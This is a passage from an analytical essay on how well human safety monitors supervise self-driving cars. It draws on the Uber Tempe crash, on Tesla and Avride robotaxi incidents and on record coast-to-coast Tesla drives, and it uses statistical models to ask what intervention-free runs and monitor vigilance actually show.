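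The argument against Uber is that it relied on one person's unbroken attention for hours at a time and hardly ever checked whether that person was paying attention. The company gave Vasquez a performance award for the last quarter of 2017 based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which required anyone to check where she was looking. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that automation complacency affected the managers as well. He argued that they had removed the co-driver partly because the car was performing so well, much as Vasquez relaxed after 73 uneventful laps.

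Vasquez's guilty plea settled only her own criminal liability, and no court tried the question of Uber's. Gizmodo took the plea to mean that the human operator was to blame, but Uber can be to blame as well. Vasquez was responsible for breaking a rule she knew, and Uber for arranging its tests so that one person breaking that rule could kill someone. Uber had already dismissed nine people for using phones, and this had not fixed the problem, so punishing individual drivers was not an adequate safeguard.

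### Tesla's robotaxi crashes

Tesla kept its accounts of robotaxi crashes confidential until May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* covers 17 crashes from July 2025 to March 2026, all in Austin with a monitor aboard. In six of them, another road user hit the stationary robotaxi, and a monitor could have done little. In several of the others, the monitor might have helped.

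In July 2025, a robotaxi stopped at the side of a street and failed to continue. The monitor asked for support, and a remote employee took over, turned left, and drove the car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. Someone suffered a minor injury, probably the monitor, since there were no passengers.

The monitor could probably stop the car but not steer it, since Tesla's monitors in Austin sat in the passenger seat that summer. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* puts the monitor behind the wheel, which conflicts with other reports from the time. The monitor would also have had little time to react, since a car that accelerates at 1.5 m/s² reaches 8 mph in 2.4 seconds, less time than an average takeover takes. In its account, Tesla does not say whether the monitor tried to stop the car, whether the stop button worked during remote driving,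 or how clearly the remote driver could see the kerb.

The same thing happened in January 2026, when a monitor asked for help with navigation and a remote driver steered the car into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Electrek (2026) reported a third crash under remote driving, in Houston at 2 mph. Tesla's report to the federal government on that crash was its first to list a remote operator as the driver. In Tempe, the monitor failed to correct the software, whereas in Austin the monitors asked for help and the remote drivers who provided it crashed the cars.

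In another crash, in October 2025, the software was driving a robotaxi past a house at 18 mph, after turning left into a residential street, when the car's side mirror struck a trailer hitch sticking out into the road. Even with a quick reaction and hard braking, a monitor with a stop button would have had to press it about 15 metres before the hitch, and it is hard to see from that distance whether a mirror will clear an obstacle. A test driver at the wheel could have steered slightly to one side. Tesla has not said whether the monitor noticed the hitch.

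### Avride's crashes in Texas

The self-driving company Avride puts its monitors in the driver's seat, where they can steer, brake and accelerate. It has carried passengers in Dallas through Uber's app since December 2025. In May 2026, NHTSA began investigating the competence of Avride's system after a series of crashes. *Uber partner Avride is under investigation for self-driving crashes* (2026) reports 16 crashes, all with a test driver in the driver's seat, and Avride declined to explain why the drivers had not intervened. Jones (2026), in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*, found only one case in which the test driver reportedly tried to intervene.

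In Dallas in December 2025, an Avride car hit the door of a parked truck, causing a minor injury. The test driver had the controls needed to brake or steer away. The public accounts do not establish how suddenly the door appeared in the car's path or where the test driver was looking.

Avride offered a partial explanation in August, when it recalled the software in 223 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), which counts 21 incidents, the company wrote that its cars could move into an adjacent lane with too little warning for the test driver to prevent a collision. This is plausible because if two cars are 1.5 metres apart and one moves sideways at 1 metre per second, they touch in 1.5 seconds, which is enough time only for a driver who is already prepared.

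But the explanation covers only sideways movements. The Autopian reported that in the crash videos NHTSA also saw Avride's cars fail to slow for stopped vehicles ahead and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. A test driver usually has longer to notice such hazards. Some of Avride's drivers may have expected the car to brake, like the drivers on Victor and colleagues' test track who watched an obstacle approach and hit it. Avride's drivers may also have been distracted. Avride has pointed out that its cars crashed steadily less often per mile, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, but this doesn't explain why the test drivers failed to prevent the crashes that did happen.

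### Which failings have recurred

| Failing in Tempe | Tesla robotaxis | Avride |
|---|---|---|
| Only one person aboard to supervise | Yes, with remote staff on call | Yes |
| Too little warning for the monitor | Undisclosed | Yes, by the company's own account |
| Hard braking held back by design | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Carmaker's own emergency braking switched off | Does not apply, as Tesla makes both car and software | Undisclosed |
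| Cabin video rarely reviewed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Monitor distracted by a phone | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The clearest similarity is between Uber and Avride, which both relied on a test driver to correct the software when it gave little or no warning. Avride changed its software between January and March 2026 to restrict risky lane changes. In July it began adding a collision warning for the test driver, more than seven years after Uber switched Volvo's warning back on.

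Avride's software also failed in a different way from Uber's. Uber's car did not brake when it should have. Reuters' *US Opens Probe Into Start-Up Avride Self-Driving Crashes in Texas* (2026) reports that NHTSA suspected Avride's cars of "inappropriate assertiveness". A monitor who has learned to expect hesitation may be unprepared for a sudden swerve.

Federal crash reporting, which did not exist in 2018, helped NHTSA find the pattern in Avride's crashes within about five months, before anyone had died. It works less well when a company withholds information. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in New Jersey that killed Phillip Eastman. Tesla reported that its driver assistance was engaged but redacted the details, so the public cannot tell whether the person at the wheel was watching the road, received a warning or tried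 to steer back. That person had every control that Vasquez had.

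## What coast-to-coast drives have shown

Between December 2025 and May 2026, four crews crossed North America in Teslas using supervised driver assistance and reported that they never had to take over. How much this proves depends on what each crew counted as an intervention and on how many other crews tried and failed.

### The crossings of 1995 and 2015

In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University travelled about 2,850 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego in Navlab 5, a minivan that steered itself with a camera and a computer while they worked the accelerator and brake. *Tesla's First Coast-to-Coast Drive with Zero Human Intervention*, an article in the newsletter AGI Friday, reports that 98.2% of the miles were hands-free, so the researchers steered for about 50 miles. Controlling the speed gave them a reason to watch the traffic all the way, a reason that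 the monitor of a modern self-driving car lacks.

In 2015 the car-parts supplier Delphi sent an Audi with radar, laser scanners and cameras from San Francisco to New York. The car controlled its speed as well as its steering, and an engineer sat behind the wheel to take over. It covered about 3,400 miles in nine days and, by Delphi's count, drove itself for 99% of the distance. The trip averaged under 400 miles a day, so the crew could keep to ordinary working hours.

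Such percentages are a poor measure of the monitor's work. The monitor may have driven the remaining 1% of Delphi's route, about 34 miles, in one long stretch of roadworks or in several hundred brief corrections.

### Roy's first attempts

Alex Roy, an investor who had trained as a test driver at the developer Argo AI, wanted a fixed course for comparing versions of Tesla's software. He chose the Cannonball Run, an unofficial drive between New York and Los Angeles on which drivers stop only for fuel or charging. Later reports give a total of 32 interventions for his first attempt, in December 2024. Roy confirms the number in *We Set The First Tesla FSD Cannonball Run Record* but calls the interventions disengagements and sorts them by cause. The drivers took over 21 times for charging, seven times for safety and twice because of navigation errors, and the system switched itself off twice.

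Roy and a co-driver covered 2,833 miles in 45 hours 36 minutes. They agreed to take over only for a critical safety problem or a significant navigation error, and to switch the system back on as soon as it was safe. They used no devices that simulate a hand on the wheel. Three cameras and a GPS recorder documented the drive, and outside witnesses followed the car's position live.

The second attempt, later that month, failed. Roy writes in *Tesla FSD Cannonball Run 002* that newer software handled the charging stops better but could not cope with a rainstorm in Indiana. The car warned of obstructed cameras and the system kept switching itself off, so the crew gave up after 1,997 miles, 836 short of the finish. Before the rain made the system unusable, it had been on for 99.51% of the drive, compared with 98.52% on the completed one. The failed drive's figure is higher only because Roy stopped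 counting at that point. He estimated that the figure for the whole trip would have been below 70%.

A further run in early 2025 needed 5 minutes 20 seconds of human input, according to EVXL's *Tesla FSD v14.3.2 Cannonball Claim* (2026).

### Four drives with a reported zero

David Moss, who sells laser scanners for construction work, drove 2,732 miles from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, in the last days of 2025. According to Tesla North's *How to Drive 2,700 Miles Across the US* (2026), he announced a "fully autonomous" drive with no disengagements, even for parking. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) more cautiously describes "one of the first verified coast-to-coast drives", and a footnote in Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Helps a Customer Maintain Independence* (2026) states that a car with this system "is not autonomous".

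The best evidence for Moss's result comes from Business Insider, which checked the car's telemetry and travel logs. Guessing Headlights' *Tesla Driver Logs 11,000 Miles Without Touching the Wheel* reports that these records confirmed more than 11,000 consecutive miles without manual input between 25 November and 31 December. Such records can show that nobody touched the controls, but not where Moss was looking or how near the car came to a collision. According to Teslarati, Moss said there were no close calls.

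Accounts of how Moss supervised the car differ. Reid (2026), in *First person in the world to travel the US coast-to-coast*, writes that Moss used his phone and recorded a podcast during the drive, while staying awake and alert. Moss told Business Insider that he had not tried using his phone with his eyes off the road. Both accounts can be true if he used his phone only to talk, but telemetry from the controls can't show whether he did.

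Three weeks later, Roy, Warren Ahner and Paul Pham drove 3,081 miles from Los Angeles to New York, partly through snow squalls. Hurd (2026) reports in *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York* that they recorded the entire drive on two cameras. The system disengaged once, when Roy accidentally touched the wheel.

In May 2026, Dan Burkland and two others drove from New York to the Los Angeles area and reported no interventions, even for parking. Tesla North's *Tesla’s FSD Just Set a New Cannonball Run Record* (2026) gives their time to the second. They beat Roy's time by more than eight hours, but their route was 248 miles shorter and they reported no rain or snow.

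Later that month, Moss, Devin Olsen and a third driver, Spencer, crossed Canada from Vancouver to Halifax. Olsen listed construction, animals on the road and poor weather among the difficulties, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Just Drove Itself Across All of Canada* (2026). Alvarez (2026) notes in *Tesla FSD Supervised completes first coast-to-coast drive across Canada* that a live public tracker logged the trip.

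| Drive | Named crew | Distance | Total time | Main evidence | Reported disengagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy, December 2024 | 2 | 2,833 miles | 45 h 36 min | Video, GPS, witnesses | 32 |
| Roy, second attempt | 2 | 1,997 miles, unfinished | Not given | Log sorted by cause | 14 |
| Moss, December 2025 | 1 | 2,732 miles | 68 h | Telemetry and travel logs | 0 |
| Roy, January 2026 | 3 | 3,081 miles | 58 h 22 min | Video from two cameras | 1, accidental |
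| Burkland, May 2026 | 3 | 2,833 miles | 49 h 56 min | The team's own report | 0 |
| Canada, May 2026 | 3 | 3,760 miles | 117 h | Live public tracker | 0 |

The crews had very different amounts of rest. In January, Roy's car drove for about 48 hours, at an average of 64 mph, and charged for 10 hours 11 minutes. If the three people shared the supervision equally, each supervised for about 16 hours in two and a half days, but they had to sleep in the moving car or while it charged. The Canadian crew travelled in daily stages. Spencer (2026), in *1,263 km autonomous drive across Canada with zero interventions*, gives one day's distance as 788 miles. At Roy's average speed that takes about 12 hours, or four hours of supervision each if shared equally.

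The accounts name no co-driver for Moss, and if he drove alone, he had no such relief. At the moving speeds of Roy's completed drives, 64 to 71 mph, Moss would have spent 38 to 43 hours at the wheel. That is 14 or 15 hours in every 24, well above the 11-hour limit for American truckers. The clean result doesn't show that his schedule was safe, because if the car made no serious error, the trip didn't test whether he could still have caught one.

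### What the crews counted

The number of disengagements depends heavily on which ones are counted. Roy's first attempt had 32 in all, 11 excluding those for charging, and seven counting only those related to safety.

Moss's definition, which ruled out touching the wheel or pedals even while parking, was stricter than most. Tesla's counter, added to the car's main screen in May 2026, is more lenient. It shows the miles since the last intervention and, according to TeslaOracle's article on it, resets when the person takes the wheel, brakes, or presses the accelerator to escape a dangerous situation. Basenor's *FSD V14.3.3 Now Tracks Your Intervention-Free Driving Stats* (2026), citing a Tesla owner, reports that driving by hand while the system is off doesn't reset it. An owner could therefore park by hand every evening without ending a streak.

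Pressing the accelerator causes particular confusion. The FSD Community Tracker, where owners log their drives, counts it as a disengagement when the driver presses the pedal to avoid being rear-ended after the car brakes needlessly, but counts a light tap when the car hesitates as an intervention. By that definition, a driver could tap the pedal repeatedly on a coast-to-coast drive and still truthfully report no disengagements.

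Trackers can also overcount the distance the system drove. Tessie's *About Self-Driving Stats* explains that the logging service may count the last half-mile of a trip as self-driven even if it can't determine whether the system was still on. That could hide a person parking the car by hand. The Canadian crew's tracker may not have had this weakness.

Changing the route usually doesn't count as an intervention. Roy's 2024 rules let the crew adjust the route and the maximum speed while the system drove, so a monitor who disliked the look of a junction could send the car another way without touching the wheel. In January 2026, one member of his crew was stranded at a rest stop in Pennsylvania, and the others took a 90-minute detour to fetch him without switching the system off. BGR's *A Tesla Drove Across The US Without Human Influence In Record Time* reports that they also had to clean the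 cameras to keep the system performing well. None of this counts as a person having to take the wheel, but the cleaning was essential help if the question is whether the car could have made the trip empty.

Moss planned his route to protect his streak. According to DIY Wrap Club, a vendor's blog that interviewed him, he avoided border checkpoints, where he expected to have to take over however well the car drove, and he added miles rather than risk ending the streak. Hurd points out that finishing in South Carolina also avoided the Northeast in winter. These choices were sensible for a personal goal, but they make the result a poor guide to how the car would perform on a route that someone else picked.

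AGI Friday originally wrote that someone had followed Moss to a remote place with a mobile charging station because nobody wanted to risk driving anywhere difficult. A reader objected that Moss had visited a test track without a charger and that nobody had followed him. The newsletter had relied on a post by Kyle Conner, one of the hosts, who wrote that they "didn't want to risk any non-FSD mileage" and so brought the charger to the car. AGI Friday acknowledged in the comments that it had given a slightly unfair impression. The corrected article says that a charger was brought to Moss once, towards the end of the trip, and that he otherwise used normal charging stations.

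The correction removes any suggestion that a support vehicle accompanied the drive, but Conner's post still shows that people around Moss arranged things to protect the streak. Bringing the charger over saved very few miles, but they were difficult ones, since charging had accounted for 21 of Roy's 32 disengagements a year earlier.

Technology Evangelist's *Tesla “Full Self-Driving”* (2025) describes an ordinary owner's family weekend of about 1,300 miles in a Model 3, during which the driver steered by hand for a mile or two. The driver corrected the car when it chose the wrong lane at a traffic light, and a small mistake in a car park needed a moment's attention. At that rate, the chance of driving Moss's 2,732 miles without a correction is about 1.5%. Moss may have had better software or easier roads, but he may also have let the car make harmless errors that this owner corrected.

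A driver protecting a streak may also wait when the error could cause harm. When the live counter appeared, Chuck Cook, an experienced tester of Tesla's system, warned that it "incentivizes not disengaging when it might be necessary". Moss told DIY Wrap Club that he would have ended the streak without hesitation if safety had required it. A record of zero disengagements can't confirm that, because it includes no case in which he did so.

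### How much a clean drive proves

Suppose that the car needs a takeover with probability *p* in any given mile, and that each mile is independent of the others. The chance of *n* miles without a takeover is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ *e*⁻ᵖⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting *e*⁻ᵖⁿ to 0.05 gives *pn* = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, so the bound is almost exactly 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

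| Clean run | Miles | Takeover rates it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Moss, coast to coast | 2,732 | Above one per 910 miles |
| Canadian crossing | 3,760 | Above one per 1,250 miles |
| Moss, whole streak to mid-January 2026 | 12,961 | Above one per 4,300 miles |

A car that needed a takeover every 1,000 miles on average would still complete Moss's route without one about one time in 15. His longer streak is much better evidence. SlashGear's *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* reports that he reached 20,000 miles in July 2026, which would lower the bound to one takeover per 6,700 miles.

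The rule assumes a constant failure rate, but driving on an empty motorway is much easier than parking in a crowded car park. A long drive contains thousands of motorway miles and only a few dozen parking manoeuvres. If a crew stops 21 times to charge, as Roy's did in 2024, and the car parks correctly every time, the same reasoning excludes only failure rates above 13% per stop (1 − 0.05^(1/21)). A car that fails at one stop in eight would still have about a 6% chance of parking correctly at all 21. Software updates also change the failure rate, so an average across several versions may not be accurate for any of them.

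Takeovers aren't independent either. In Roy's second attempt, one storm caused a cluster of them that nobody could have predicted from any number of dry miles. Errors can also depend on small details of a scene. Guy Mangiamele of AMCI Testing, which tested the system over 1,000 miles, found that it could handle the same junction many times and then inexplicably fail (quoted in Dnistran, 2025, *Tesla Fan Attempts Coast-To-Coast FSD Drive*).

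The monitor must also keep to a fixed threshold for taking over. If the monitor waits longer as the streak grows, the later miles are free of takeovers partly because the threshold has risen. Even with a fixed threshold, the bound applies only to that monitor's takeovers, not to errors the monitor tolerated or failed to notice.

### The attempts that failed

The rule of three also requires someone to choose the drive before knowing how it ends, but news outlets choose which drives to cover afterwards. In September 2025, Justin Demaree and a friend set out from San Diego to cross the country with Tesla's system. About 60 miles into the trip, the car hit a metal ramp lying in the road at roughly 75 mph, without braking or swerving. Nobody was hurt, but the repair estimate exceeded $22,000, mostly for a battery that already had a fault. The attempt became known because Demaree published a video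 of it, but someone who has to take the wheel in a car park on the first morning has little reason to tell anyone.

Fortune (2025) reported a crowd-sourced figure of 724 motorway miles per critical intervention for the software of January 2025. At that rate, a single car would have roughly a 2.3% chance of covering 2,732 miles without a critical intervention, but if 50 owners tried, there would be roughly a 69% chance that at least one succeeded. Someone who heard only of that success would apply the rule of three and wrongly conclude that critical interventions occurred less than once per 910 miles.

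Nobody knows how many owners have tried such a drive. The Canadian drive is stronger evidence in this respect because its tracker let people follow the car in real time, so a failure would have been hard to hide. Roy announced his first runs as a series and published the one that failed. Moss's streak is harder to interpret because Business Insider checked 11,000 miles of a road trip that Guessing Headlights puts at more than 18,700. A takeover rate for the whole trip would have to include the other miles, which number more than 7,000.

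Pooling the logs of many owners avoids picking out one success, but a few careless or unusually strict testers could shift the average considerably. *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, on Dominik Roth's blog, finds that 76% of testers' records for version 14 of the software contain no critical disengagement, so any average depends on the other quarter of the records.

### Why death rates need far more miles

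In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to fatal crashes, which are much rarer than takeovers. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death, the equivalent of about 100,000 of Moss's crossings. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

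That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, a developer would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human death rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Testing for less serious events takes fewer miles. For reported crashes, which happen about 190 times per 100 million miles, the rule of three requires about 1.6 million crash-free miles. Moss's 12,961 miles are less than 1% of that.

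Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety, at least for deaths and injuries, and that developers need other methods. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, reply that developers usually have some evidence of safety before road testing. It may come from simulations, or from a simple backup system that stops the car safely and that engineers can verify by conventional means. Bayesian statistics can combine this earlier evidence with the road test results.

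Suppose that before the road tests an assessor is confident to degree *c* that the car meets a goal of *g* deaths per mile. The assessor says nothing more about the likely rate, so Zhao and colleagues take the least favourable distribution that fits this belief. With no deaths, it puts the probability *c* exactly at the goal and the rest just above the human rate, *h*. Bayes' theorem then gives the number of miles needed for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver:

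*n* = ln(19(1 − *c*)/*c*) ÷ (*h* − *g*)

The 19 comes from 95% confidence, which corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. If the goal is to be 100 times safer than human drivers, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car meets it needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence. An assessor who starts at only 10% needs 476 million, well above RAND's figure. The two methods agree when the prior confidence is about 49%.

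Zhao and colleagues' argument depends on justifying 90% confidence, before any road testing, that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver, and a sceptic could accept their mathematics but reject that starting figure. They acknowledge that engineers can't yet prove that a machine-learning system is designed correctly, so they look to simpler backup systems to justify the confidence.

A single crossing adds very little evidence under either method. By the same formula, 2,732 miles without a death would raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 90.0003%. These calculations also concern cars that drive without supervision, whereas a supervised car's miles reflect the combined performance of the car and its monitor.

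### Progress on one route

The crossings are much better evidence of what the system can do than of how often it fails. One well-documented success shows that a supervised Tesla can cross the United States without a deliberate takeover, however many other attempts failed. Roy's January drive is such a success if the video matches his account. It included city streets, charging stops and snow as well as motorways.

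Roy's drives also show that the system improved. His crews took over for safety seven times in 2,833 miles in December 2024 and not once in 3,081 miles in January 2026. If the rate of takeovers had stayed the same, the chance that all seven would fall in the earlier drive would be about 0.6% (0.479⁷, since that drive made up 47.9% of the combined distance). The crews, the weather and the direction of travel differed. A team aiming for zero may also have waited longer before taking over, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

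After the storm in Indiana, Roy concluded that the cameras, not the software, limited the system. Thirteen months later, a car with the same generation of hardware but newer software got through snow squalls, so the software must have been part of the problem.

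## Whether a monitor still protects as faults become rare

As a self-driving car improves, its monitor has fewer errors to correct. The experiments on vigilance suggest that this makes the monitor more likely to miss the next one. If the monitor's attention declines faster than the car improves, the two together can become more dangerous for a time.

### A model of the car and its monitor

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat a test car and its monitor as a single system. A failure endangers other people when the car makes a dangerous fault and the monitor doesn't deal with it. The rate of these unprevented failures is therefore

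*u* = *f* × *m*

where *f* is the number of dangerous faults per mile and *m* is the probability that the monitor fails to deal with one. A monitor who brakes too late or swerves into another car has missed the fault in this sense, even if they saw it.

To argue that a road test is safe, a developer should show that the monitor is alert and can respond in time, that the monitor handles failures adequately, and that a person can effectively supervise a car that fails in this way and this often. The last condition means that a lower fault rate isn't always better. Koopman and Osyk distinguish five regions of fault frequency:

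| Dangerous faults | What they expect of the monitor |
|---|---|
| Every few seconds | The monitor should end the test, because the car doesn't belong on a public road |
| Moderately frequent | Stays attentive because another fault is likely soon. The main risks are a clumsy response and, eventually, fatigue |
| Infrequent | Loses focus and may respond late or wrongly |
| Very infrequent, and the system detects most of them | May be disengaged, but can cope if a warning comes early enough |
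| Almost never | Is there in case the car is worse than its developer believes. Their effectiveness is hard to assess |

The probability of a miss rises from the top of the table to the bottom while the number of faults falls. Koopman and Osyk expect the worst combination in the middle, where the car still fails often enough to be dangerous but too rarely to keep the monitor alert.

Their curves are hypothetical rather than measured. One is for monitors who remain fairly effective as faults become rare, and the other is for monitors who don't. On the less favourable curve, the supervised prototype is for a while more dangerous than an ordinary car with an ordinary driver. They conclude that developers should tighten supervision as a prototype's faults go from moderately frequent to infrequent, and that relaxing it would be a dangerous mistake.

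### Three invented cars

The figures in this table are invented to show how the multiplication works.

| Car | Dangerous faults | Share the monitor misses | Unprevented failures | Failures the monitor prevents per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 per 100 miles | 1 in 10,000 | 1 per million miles | 9,999 |
| Middle | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 20 | 1 per 200,000 miles | 95 |
| Late | 1 per 10 million miles | 1 in 2 | 1 per 20 million miles | 0.05 |

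The middle car makes a hundredth as many dangerous faults as the early car, but its monitor misses 500 times as large a share of them, so five times as many get through. The late car's monitor misses half the dangerous faults, ten times the share that the middle car's monitor misses. The late car is still by far the safest, because it makes a thousandth as many dangerous faults as the middle car.

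In general, if an improvement divides the fault rate by *k*, the pair becomes less safe only if the probability of a miss rises by more than a factor of *k*. For small changes, treat *m* as a function of *f* and differentiate:

d*u*/d*f* = *m* + *f* × d*m*/d*f*

A better car makes the pair less safe when this is negative, which happens when

−(*f*/*m*) × d*m*/d*f* > 1

For missed faults to become more frequent as faults become rarer, a 1% fall in the fault rate must raise the probability of a miss by more than 1%. If the monitor gets worse by less than that, fewer faults are missed overall.

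The decline also has a limit, because the worst a monitor can do is miss every fault. In this example, the early car and its monitor together let through one failure per million miles. Once the car alone makes less than one dangerous fault per million miles, the pair is safer than it was at the start, even if the monitor catches nothing. The pair can be less safe than at the start only while the car makes between one dangerous fault per 100 miles and one per million.

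### How steeply misses rise

The experiments on attention, such as the one by Nkusi and colleagues, support the direction of the model better than its steepness. None of them compares misses across a hundredfold range of fault rates, which is the difference between the early car and the middle one.

For some faults, the monitor's miss rate may be unable to rise steeply. In a test-track study by Victor and colleagues, 28% of the drivers hit the obstacle. A monitor who already misses 28% of such faults can get worse by a factor of 3.6 at most, so the car and monitor together become safer if an improvement to the car cuts these faults by more than a factor of 3.6. The pair can get much worse only if the monitor starts out nearly perfect. A trained test driver may be nearly perfect at correcting frequent, familiar faults, but probably not at responding to an obstacle that appears three seconds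 ahead.

Road tests can hardly measure the miss rate directly. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the early car's monitors miss no more than one fault in 10,000 takes about 30,000 dangerous faults without a miss, which means driving 3 million miles. Showing that the middle car's monitors miss no more than one in 20 takes about 60 faults and 600,000 miles. For the late car, catching five faults in a row would show that its monitors miss fewer than half, but five faults would take about 50 million miles to occur. Developers can stage faults much faster on a closed course, but drivers there expect them.

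### Whether rare faults are also harder

Engineers can most easily find and repair the faults that occur often, so the faults that remain are likely to be unusual. A monitor may have trouble recognising something they have never seen the car do. The share of faults the monitor misses can therefore rise even if their attention doesn't change.

This kind of rise in the miss rate doesn't make the car and its monitor less safe. Suppose that in every 10,000 miles a car makes 99 easy faults and one hard one, and that the monitor misses one in 10,000 of the easy faults and one in 20 of the hard ones. The monitor then misses about six faults per million miles, five of them hard. If engineers repair all the easy faults, the average miss rate rises from 0.06% to 5%, but the number of missed faults falls from about six per million miles to five. Safety gets worse only if the monitor gets worse at handling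 the remaining faults or the repairs create new ones.

A developer who sees the miss rate rise therefore needs to know why, because harder faults call for training on those faults, whereas declining attention calls for shorter shifts or a second person.

The multiplication also depends on whether the car and the monitor tend to make errors at the same time. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars and defends supervised testing, argues that their errors should be reasonably independent. He adds in *Safety Drivers for Robocars* (2018) that a complicated scene may confuse the software but make the driver more careful, so that the driver misses fewer faults there than on average. Low sun or heavy rain could have the opposite effect, since cameras and people both see badly in them. An average miss rate from clear days would then be too low for the conditions in which the car fails most.

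### What warnings and automatic braking change

Warnings split the car's faults into two groups. If the system detects a share *d* of its dangerous faults in time to warn the monitor, the rate becomes

*u* = *f* × [*d* × *m*₁ + (1 − *d*) × *m*₂]

where *m*₁ is the probability of missing a fault with a warning and *m*₂ the probability of missing a silent one.

Suppose the middle car warns of half its dangerous faults, and the monitor misses one in 200 of those but still one in 20 of the silent ones. Unprevented failures fall from one per 200,000 miles to one per 364,000. If the car warns of nine faults in ten, they fall to about one per million miles. Even then, silent faults cause more than half of the remaining failures, so better fault detection helps more than a louder alarm.

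The benefit can disappear if the monitor relies on the warnings. Templeton says a driver may look away because they believe the car will beep if somebody is in front of it. If warnings for half the faults lead the monitor to miss one silent fault in 10 instead of one in 20, failures rise to one per 190,000 miles, slightly worse than with no warnings. Separate collision detectors also tend to produce too many false alarms, and Templeton suggests a sound whenever the software dismisses something as a sensor error. That would have helped only if the sound were rare enough for the driver to take it seriously each time.

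An inattention alarm responds to the monitor's lapses, not to the car's faults. According to Carscoops, a passenger filmed one of Tesla's paid safety drivers, who fell asleep at least three times on a single ride and was woken by the car's warning chime. The chime shortened the lapses, but nobody was supervising the car for some seconds each time.

Automatic emergency braking works without the monitor. A separate braking system that prevents half of the failures the monitor misses would halve the middle car's rate, to one per 400,000 miles. It would prevent fewer if its sensors had the same weaknesses as the main system's, and its false alarms may cause rear-end collisions.

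### What fleet data can show

Crash rates reflect how often the software makes a dangerous fault multiplied by the share of those faults the monitor misses, but crash reports give neither number. By mid-January 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes of its Austin robotaxis, all with a monitor aboard, over an estimated 800,000 miles. That is one crash per 57,000 miles, though with so few crashes the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 34,000 to 105,000. The count includes crashes that other drivers caused and leaves out every crash that a monitor prevented. Without monitors, the crash rate would have been far higher if they were catching nine in ten dangerous faults, but only slightly higher if they were catching one in ten.

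Removing the monitors could show how much they had contributed to safety. Tesla began removing them from rides with paying passengers in January 2026, as Electrek reported at the time, but The Drive's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin Without Safety Monitors Are Accompanied by Cars* (2026) describes staff following in separate vehicles. A company is also likely to remove monitors first where its software works best, so a before-and-after comparison would underestimate their value. A fairer test would run the same software on the same roads and choose at random which trips have a monitor.

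Supervised private cars provide even less data. David Moss's streak ended after about 13,000 miles, when he took over for safety on snowy roads, according to AGI Friday's *Is Tesla Still Faking It?*. The 20,000 miles reported in July must come from a later streak or a looser count. One takeover in 13,000 miles would put his car near the invented middle car, but a single event is compatible with rates from one per 3,500 miles to one per 500,000 miles. His takeover shows that he could still respond after a very long clean run, but one success is weak evidence of how often he would fail to respond.

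Driverless fleets provide better evidence about very rare faults. KRFO's *Minneapolis Moves to Require Human Monitors in Driverless Cars* reports that Waymo now completes more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Assuming five miles per ride, its cars cover 10 million miles in about four weeks. A car as good as the invented late one would be expected to have one dangerous fault over that distance. Such data can show that a car no longer needs a monitor, but not how well monitors performed beforehand. The comparison with human drivers is also disputed. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, published in January, Zipper (2026) answered "We Don't Know".

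### The case for supervised testing

Templeton accepts that testing with safety drivers puts the public at risk, and compares it with teaching a teenager to drive. Learners practise on public roads with an instructor who may have only a second brake pedal, even though at first only the learner benefits. But lessons from one test car can improve every car in the fleet. Templeton also notes that pizza delivery puts people at risk for a much smaller benefit.

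The comparison between a monitor and a driving instructor fits an early prototype best. A learner makes frequent mistakes during a roughly hour-long lesson, which keeps the instructor busy, and most of these are mistakes the instructor has seen before. A mature prototype can drive well for weeks and then do something no learner would. Templeton concedes that supervising a car is harder than instructing because it takes so long, and that companies with billions to spend can afford safer alternatives where they exist.

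Templeton's test is whether the car and crew together are about as safe as an ordinary driver. Templeton estimates that an ordinary driver has roughly one police-reported accident per 500,000 miles and one injury accident per 2 million. If every unprevented failure led to a police-reported accident, the invented early car would be twice as safe as that driver, the middle car two and a half times as dangerous, and the late car 40 times as safe. A second person who caught 60% of the faults that the middle car's test driver missed would make that car as safe as the ordinary driver. Templeton favours crews of two for this reason, and because a colleague makes the work less boring and lets the driver look away for a moment.

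Professional programmes offer some support. Google estimated that its test drivers prevented 13 contacts in about 424,000 miles, or one per 33,000 miles. That rate is close to the invented middle car's, and at a miss rate of one in 20, the drivers would be expected to have missed less than one contact over the whole period. Even if they missed nothing, 13 successes out of 13 rule out only miss rates above 21%.

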